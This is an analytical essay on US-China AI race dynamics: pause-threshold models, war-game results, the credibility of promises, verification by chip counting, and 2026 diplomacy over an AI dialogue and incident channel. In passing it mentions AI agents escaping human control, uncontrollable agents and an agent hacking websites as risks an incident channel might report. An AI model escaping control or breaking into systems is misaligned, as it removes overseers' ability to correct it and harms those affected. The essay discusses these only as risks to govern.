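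The fourth step may affect democratic and authoritarian governments differently. Katzke and Futerman worry that a successful American project would make a coup much easier, and so destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to defend. A dictator might welcome that much power over his own country, so this step would give him less reason to hold back than it gives a democratic government. But if Shih is right that China's leaders fear someone inside the party using AI against them, they would have an obvious reason to fear the head of a Chinese superintelligence project.

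### How much fear makes a pause worthwhile?

In a preprint, Roussel and colleagues try to calculate how bad a disaster must be before a state would choose to pause. Their model has two states, each of which either races or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. Drawing on surveys of AI researchers, they put the risk of disaster at 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. In the model, racing also gives a state a better chance of winning against a rival that pauses.

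On their scale, a safe win is worth 1 and complete defeat is worth 0. The cost of a disaster, C, measures how far below 0 it falls. A state pauses when its rival pauses if C is at least

W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × L − 1

and it pauses even when its rival races if C is at least

sW ÷ (1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × L − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes everything. L is the state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice, and s is the safety level of a state that races, 0.85. B is the boost from racing, which equals 0.15 divided by σ, a measure of technological uncertainty. The formulas give the following thresholds, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1 unless the table gives another value:

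| State | Pauses if its rival pauses when C is at least | Pauses even if its rival races when C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level, but W is only 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Level, but σ is 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Ahead, with an 88% chance of winning | Any cost | 1.4 |
| Behind, with a 12% chance of winning | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In a winner-takes-all race between evenly matched states, both race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause, as in an assurance game. Greater uncertainty lowers both thresholds, because a state that isn't sure racing will bring victory has less to gain from it.

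The last two rows show how position in the race can look like a difference in caution. If C is 3, the state ahead pauses even though its rival races, while the state behind races even though its rival has paused. Both think a disaster would be equally bad, but the state behind has more to gain from extra speed. An observer might still call the leader responsible and the laggard reckless.

This is consistent with the idea that a country behind in the race gains from a shared ceiling on capability, because a ceiling would let it catch up. A mutual pause in this model, by contrast, leaves the gap between the states unchanged, and one of them still wins in the end, though more safely.

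Roussel and colleagues assume that both states assign the same cost, C, to a disaster, and leave unequal beliefs to future work. But each state's threshold depends only on its own C, so the formulas also work when the states disagree. Suppose two evenly matched rivals put C at 5 and 1. The state at 1 races whatever happens, and the state at 5 races too, because it would give way only above 8.9. If that state raised its estimate to 10, it would pause and let its rival race alone. The worked example shows the same pattern.

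The preprint's mathematics is more convincing than its conclusion that conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume. It bases that conclusion on a rise in concern about AI since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls and government actions. But Trump repealed one of those actions, Biden's executive order, more than a year before the preprint appeared. Polls also can't show whether a government's estimate of C has risen from 1 to 1.5, which would change nothing between evenly matched rivals, or from 1 to 5. Two of the preprint's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

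### What players did in war games

Role-playing games can include spying, bluffing and war, which formal models usually leave out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams played the American and Chinese governments, and two played technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covered two years. The teams chose policies and divided their research effort, sometimes in secret, and a facilitator decided the results, often by rolling dice.

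Players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. They had its government pay for safety research and raise the subject with American companies. China's policies were also steadier because they didn't change with elections, whereas Republican presidents who replaced Democrats often broke with earlier agreements. Players portrayed the companies as less responsible than either government. The facilitator almost always gave a team the option to delay the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, but no team took it.

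Games could end badly even when the leading side was careful. In quite a few games, the side that was behind used hacking or military force to stop its rival from finishing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that laggards often started conflicts to keep a rival from locking in its power and values, even when the rival had worked hard on safety. The laggard feared defeat, and making the rival's AI safer didn't reduce that fear. The three facilitators came to think that a good outcome required an agreement that both democratic and non-democratic governments would keep their autonomy. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially with such an agreement in place.

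The portrayal of China in the games is evidence of what the players believed, not of how Beijing would act. Of the 35 games with a listed location, 34 were played in Europe or the United States and none in China. Many of the players worked on AI or were training to, and most were more comfortable playing Western roles. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, so there is little reason to trust the players' portrayal of Xi Jinping.

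The game's rules also favoured China in some ways. When the American team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitator made it pass extra tests to represent opposition in Congress or the courts, while China could nationalise companies more easily. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that nationalisation helped China coordinate its AI work safely, but this was partly a result of how they designed and ran the game. Their observations relied mostly on the facilitators' recollections, supported by written records for 17 of the 43 games.

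Players who were cautious about AI also weren't necessarily cautious about other things. In about a third of the more recent games, the Chinese team used force against Taiwan because of its chip factories. Real leaders would have more reason to hesitate, since a game lasted less than five hours on average and nobody died in the wars. Still, most groups included people who understood the dangers of AI, and the groups kept racing. This suggests knowing about the danger isn't enough to stop a race, at least among people who are playing to win.

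### States are not single actors

All the formal models treat a state as one person with one estimate of the danger. Roussel and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic. They note that politicians also compete with one another at home, so a president facing an election may choose something that is bad for the country in the long run.

The assumption matters a great deal when states differ in caution, because the caution that counts is that of the people who can decide to continue. Suppose that the government in the worked example is worried, but its companies put the dangers at only 10% and 20%. If the government can't restrain them, the country will behave like the unworried state. A worried rival that sees those companies racing will race too, however sincere the first government is about safety.

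The form of government affects who decides how cautious a country is about AI. In China, the leader's own estimate of the risk may determine this. American caution is harder to represent as a single number because the president, the states and the companies may all disagree.

The models also leave out much of what happens during a race. In most of them, a state can't slow down when it sees a warning sign and speed up again later. Roussel and colleagues don't let states continue while spending more on safety, and they assume that the race ends with the first superintelligence, although the loser might go on to build its own. They note that a 2026 RAND model by Lisa Abraham and two co-authors includes profits during the race and different beliefs about costs and timing.

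Accidents during a race could also change how worried each state is. An accident that became public in America might lead both governments to raise their estimates of the danger, but if managers in China hid an accident, neither government would change its estimate.

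## Can rivals learn how cautious the other is, and act on it?

Many American officials and technologists believe that China will race to build the most powerful AI whatever the United States does, and that the United States therefore has to get there first. If they are right about China, American restraint would achieve little. In the worked example, the worried state holds back only if it is more than about 44% confident that its rival will too. Whether a government holds back therefore depends heavily on what it can learn about its rival's caution, and whether it believes what it learns.

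### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage.
2. An authoritarian government with that advantage could make its rule permanent.
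3. China could catch up by stealing American models and building data centres quickly.
4. The United States should therefore move fast and guard its secrets. With a big enough lead, it could afford to slow down for safety at the critical moment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed something similar in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead, partly by denying rivals advanced chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped its rivals would eventually find it better to join than to compete.

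Both men fear what an authoritarian government would do with a superintelligence that worked perfectly, so neither argument requires China to be careless. This fear is a form of enmity rather than a belief about accidents, and learning that Beijing tests its models thoroughly won't ease it. Evidence of Chinese caution can only reassure people who worry that China would lose control of its AI.

### Objections to racing for a lead

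Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a race could end in defeat, war or loss of control. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks almost all of the story that China is racing was created by people associated with the United States.

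Rendall and colleagues claim only that China isn't obviously racing in public, and some Chinese statements support them. MIRI quotes Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos against "reckless competition among countries", and a passage from the September 2026 safety framework that says AI has begun to improve itself and might escape human control. But outsiders would see much the same thing if China had a secret project to build superintelligence. In October, the month their paper appeared, China proposed licences for exporting frontier models, so at least one of the missing technology controls may be coming.

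Another danger is that believing there is a race could cause one. If American leaders keep announcing that they intend to win, Chinese leaders may conclude that they have to speed up, and Americans will then feel that they were right. Rendall and colleagues offer little direct evidence that this has happened. The clearest example is probably American export controls on chips, which gave Beijing a strong reason to build up its own manufacturers.

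A country that thought it was about to lose might also attack. Rendall and colleagues consider this unlikely for now, because both countries have nuclear weapons and many leaders still think of superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

The case for a democratic lead also depends on the winner remaining a democracy. Rendall and colleagues, citing *The Manhattan Trap*, note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. A president whose AI could do the work of soldiers, police and officials would no longer need their consent, and V-Dem already reports weaker checks on the presidency. In January 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracies must not turn AI surveillance and propaganda on their own citizens. A month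 later, the Trump administration punished Anthropic in a dispute partly about surveillance of Americans.

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives up some of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would. The administration did restrict two models in June 2026, but for less than three weeks.

The objections show that mistaken confidence about China would be damaging, so better information is valuable. Even so, the United States might not be able to slow down safely alone. If China would race regardless, American restraint might just give it the lead.

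### What outsiders can see

This example uses invented numbers to compare how informative different kinds of evidence are. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that China's leaders are cautious enough to hold back if the United States does.

- Xi gives a speech about the dangers of AI. If cautious leaders would do this 90% of the time and incautious ones 70% of the time, the official's estimate should rise only to about 36%.
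- China delays its best model for safety reasons. If cautious leaders would do this half the time and incautious ones 5% of the time, the estimate should rise to about 81%.

Only the delay would raise the official's estimate past the 44% threshold, and only if outsiders can see it. If they notice just one in five Chinese delays, seeing none lowers the estimate only from 30% to 28%. If they would notice every delay, seeing none should lower it to 18%. China's secrecy therefore hides its caution as well as its carelessness, and its silence is not good evidence of either.

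An American slowdown is much easier to see than a Chinese one. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreign users in June 2026, the company told the public. A Chinese official could give a similar order to a Chinese company by telephone, and that company would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

Openness also produces conflicting signals. In November, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That same week, Trump told reporters that whoever won in AI would win. Chinese analysts can read both statements but must guess which one will become policy.

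Rivals also have to guess how long a policy will last. In 2018 Trump withdrew from Barack Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits. However open the United States had been in 2015, it could not have assured Iran that the next president would honour the deal. The Straits Times reports a similar worry from Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, who said after the Shenzhen meeting that domestic politics must not hold relations between China and the United States hostage.

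Chinese policy can change quickly too. The government defended its strict COVID controls for nearly three years, then dropped most of them within a few weeks in late 2022. Xi can't be voted out in favor of someone less cautious, but he could change his mind, and no court or legislature could hold him to a promise. Foreign governments would also have less warning of such a change than of an American election, whose date is known in advance.

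### Who would punish a broken promise?

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1994 that democracies can make their threats more credible. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down looks weak or incompetent, and voters may punish him, a penalty Fearon called an audience cost. Because an elected leader risks more by backing down, other countries should take his threats more seriously.

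In a 1997 article, Fearon distinguished two ways of making a signal costly. A leader can tie his hands, so that he suffers later if he breaks his word, or sink costs, which he bears at once whatever happens next. A public promise to limit AI ties a leader's hands if someone would punish him for breaking it, while delaying a finished model sinks a cost.

In 2008, Jessica Weeks challenged the idea that democracies make more credible threats than autocracies. She pointed out that many autocrats also answer to people who could remove them, such as senior party members or generals. This makes a threat credible only if those people can act together, they disapprove of backing down, and foreigners can see that the leader is at risk. She found that in disputes between states from 1946 to 1999, opponents resisted threats from one-party states about as often as threats from democracies, but were more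 likely to resist threats from personal dictatorships.

China has a ruling party but has moved closer to personal rule. If Victor Shih is right that nobody around Xi dares to disagree with him, few people could punish Xi for breaking a promise. Weeks's theory therefore implies that other countries should find Xi's promises less credible than those of earlier Chinese leaders who had to satisfy their colleagues.

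The evidence for audience costs is disputed. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found in 2012 that many of the disputes in the standard data didn't involve a clear threat. When they looked only at explicit demands backed by a threat of force, democracies did no better than other states.

The theory is also about threats, and a promise to be careful with AI works differently. Voters might punish a president who slowed American companies down and then watched China take the lead, so they could push him to break his promise as easily as to keep it. The 2026 midterm elections suggest that many voters now care about AI, but they are not evidence that voters would care about a promise to China.

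### Why arms control is rare

If neither government can rely on the other's word, inspectors could check it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, a 2020 article by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains why states seldom agree to inspections. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that each side is complying, but not so much that they help the other side in a war. For many weapons, no level of inspection meets both conditions, so states keep arming even though both sides would prefer a deal.

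In the 1990s, United Nations inspectors in Iraq needed access to sensitive sites to confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons. An enemy could use the same access to locate his security forces, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used the inspections to spy on him. A government that expects inspections to be used for spying will restrict them even if it has nothing illegal to hide.

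In 2023 Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identified two features that make a technology especially hard to control, and AI has both. First, its military and civilian uses look alike, so inspectors have to look closely to tell them apart. Second, it is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces, so inspectors who look closely also learn a great deal about other things.

Regime type affects how much each side would give up by accepting inspections. Reporters, investors and courts reveal a lot about American AI companies, so an inspector might add fairly little. An inspector in China would add much more, which makes inspection more useful to Washington and a bigger concession for Beijing. The Soviet Union's secret germ-weapons programme shows why Washington would still insist on inspections. But American companies also guard their training methods closely, and would object to inspectors who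 might report to a Chinese rival.

### Counting chips and data centres

Training a frontier model takes so much equipment that a rival would have trouble hiding it. For example, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the figure in Biden's order, California's law and China's draft export controls, would take about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips to finish in 90 days. This assumes that each chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and that developers achieve 40% of that speed in practice. With cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes.

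Satellites can spot data centres of this size from their buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Inspectors could also count chips, because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. A hidden site with a tenth of the chips would need two and a half years for the same run.

It is much harder to find out what the chips are doing. A data centre that is training a dangerous model looks like one that is answering customers' questions. In a 2023 paper called *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way of checking:

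1. Each chip occasionally stores a record of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a log of how it trained each model and reports the log to inspectors.
3. Inspectors take a sample of chips and compare their records with the log.
4. They repeat small parts of the training to confirm that it would produce those weights.

This runs into Coe and Vaynman's problem, since the log contains the developer's most valuable secrets. It also requires both countries to trust the chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips contained back doors, so Beijing would probably not welcome American chips that send out information about their users. Washington would have the same suspicion about Huawei's chips.

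Better training methods will make counting chips less useful. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the calculations, the hidden site could train one in 90 days. Rendall and colleagues expect that ordinary hardware will eventually be enough to build superintelligence. If so, counting chips would help only temporarily. Even a perfect count would not show how carefully a developer tests its models.

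Rendall and colleagues suggest an easier way for countries to show good intentions: each could share what it learns about making AI safe. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that stop unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. Such sharing doesn't need inspectors, because the other side can test the advice itself. It shows that a government wants its rival to avoid an accident, but not that the government itself will slow down.

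### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They also set up a Board of Trade, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that it seems to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which would exclude AI and advanced chips. The agreement to discuss AI's risks was therefore separate from the chip restrictions that Beijing most wanted to change.

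On 12 September, Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had previously wanted democracies to scale up quickly, but now called for more control over the speed of development. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others to do the same.

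The American and Chinese governments both turned down a slowdown. Trump said that a smart president was all the restraint AI needed, while Beijing said that countries should strengthen safeguards but rejected slowing development in general. Beijing's answer shows that its concern has limits, but it is poor evidence of what Beijing thinks about the danger. A general slowdown would have restrained Chinese companies too and preserved the American lead, so Beijing had reason to reject it even if its calls for restraint were only a way to hold back the United States. Beijing also had reason to distrust an American company's offer to slow down, since Amodei had argued for denying China chips.

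U.S. and Chinese officials were more willing to talk than their leaders' public remarks suggested. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), American officials announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met in Washington that week.

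The summit confirmed both. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due "by November", and a channel for reporting incidents. China's version, which ChinaTechNews quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical, but it refers to AI instead of super intelligence and puts the exchange "in November".

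Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that on 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the US-China AI dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said that the United Nations should have the central role. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, listed possible subjects, including agents that nobody can control and terrorists who obtain cyber or biological weapons. Both governments can discuss these catastrophic risks without giving up anything in the AI race.

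Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the Chinese government, has proposed that China and the United States agree on shared terms for AI risks. Without them, a channel for reporting "safety" incidents could fail at once, because the Chinese word for "safety" also means "security". American officials might expect reports of AI agents that had escaped human control, while Chinese officials sent complaints about hostile propaganda.

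### What an incident channel would need

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would probably be one reason to use the channel. He said each government would first need a system that makes its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one country tells the other, and assign technical staff to handle reports.

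Both governments have trouble meeting the first requirement. The American federal government doesn't require such reports. Chinese companies and local officials may be afraid to pass bad news up to Beijing, which can't warn Washington about an accident it doesn't know about.

The United States would probably learn more from the channel than China would. China can already read about many American incidents in the press, though often weeks late, while the United States has few other ways to learn of Chinese ones. China would therefore reveal more by using the channel honestly, so its reports would be a stronger signal of caution.

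Either government can refuse to use a channel when it is needed. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks an AI channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be near the limit of what relations between the two countries will allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

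### Shenzhen and the road to Miami

On 17 November, the day after Washington announced its new limits on rented chips, Beijing threatened countermeasures, The Straits Times reports. Trump and Xi met two days later, at the third summit of the year. The Chinese account of their talks included a call for joint management of AI's risks but did not mention the chip dispute. The two sides also promised more cooperation on AI and agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

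In Shenzhen, Trump urged care with AI and, at almost the same moment, rejected global regulation of it, The Daily Jagran (2026) reports. He went further the next day, telling reporters in Washington that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

This was a real change of tone for Trump, who had recently called warnings of catastrophe a hoax, but Xi may not have caused it. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and KJZZ notes that a series of technology failures at home had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. At the same briefing, Trump said "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese economist, told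 the newspaper that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its advantage. Bessent more or less confirmed this the same day, saying that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). In July, unnamed sources said the American hosts were cutting the summit's agenda and treating the summit as a backdrop for that meeting (Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10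 January 2027, so tariffs, minerals and chips will leave the leaders less time to discuss AI.

The table below shows how far each step had gone by early December.

| Step | What the governments have said | What is working |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both agreed to it in May and confirmed it in September | One exchange in September; neither side appears to have announced the one due in November |
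| Incident channel | Both agreed to it in September | Nothing yet; its scope is still unclear |
| Military crisis communication | Both agreed in September to speed up work on it | Officials met on 2 and 3 November, though not specifically about AI |
| Action plan on strategic stability | Both agreed in November to write one | Nothing yet |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent described an understanding in November | No joint text |
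| "Joint guardrails" | Trump announced them in November | Nothing yet |

### Cheap signals and unchanged behaviour

So far, neither government has given up much by taking these steps. The talks commit them to nothing, and either side can stop attending. No standards have been published for the guardrails or the channel, so nobody could prove that either leader had broken his word. A cautious government would have agreed to these steps, but so would one that wanted calm markets, a longer trade truce or good publicity.

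The steps may still be worth taking. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the September working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. Officials who meet regularly also learn whom to call and which questions the other side avoids. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Such a conversation could correct a mistaken belief about the rival more easily than inspections could, if each side says things the other can check.

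The incident channel could produce the first costly signal. If Beijing reported a Chinese AI agent's escape before any foreigner noticed it, the report would embarrass a national champion and reveal something about what Chinese models can do. Washington would face similar consequences if it reported an American agent's escape before the press learned of it. A government that cared only about winning would be unlikely to make either report.

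Neither country has visibly changed its behaviour because it believed the other was being careful. The chip dispute has worsened, and neither country has limited the size of the models its companies may train. China's draft rules for agents and America's restrictions on hacking models both have domestic explanations, mainly the summer's accidents.

The progress also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "as long as you and I are in charge", the two countries would never have a problem, but the American constitution requires Trump to leave office in January 2029. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents no longer have to step into every dispute. An incident channel with its own staff and written rules would be a start, and would be more likely than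 a personal relationship between leaders to survive a change of president.
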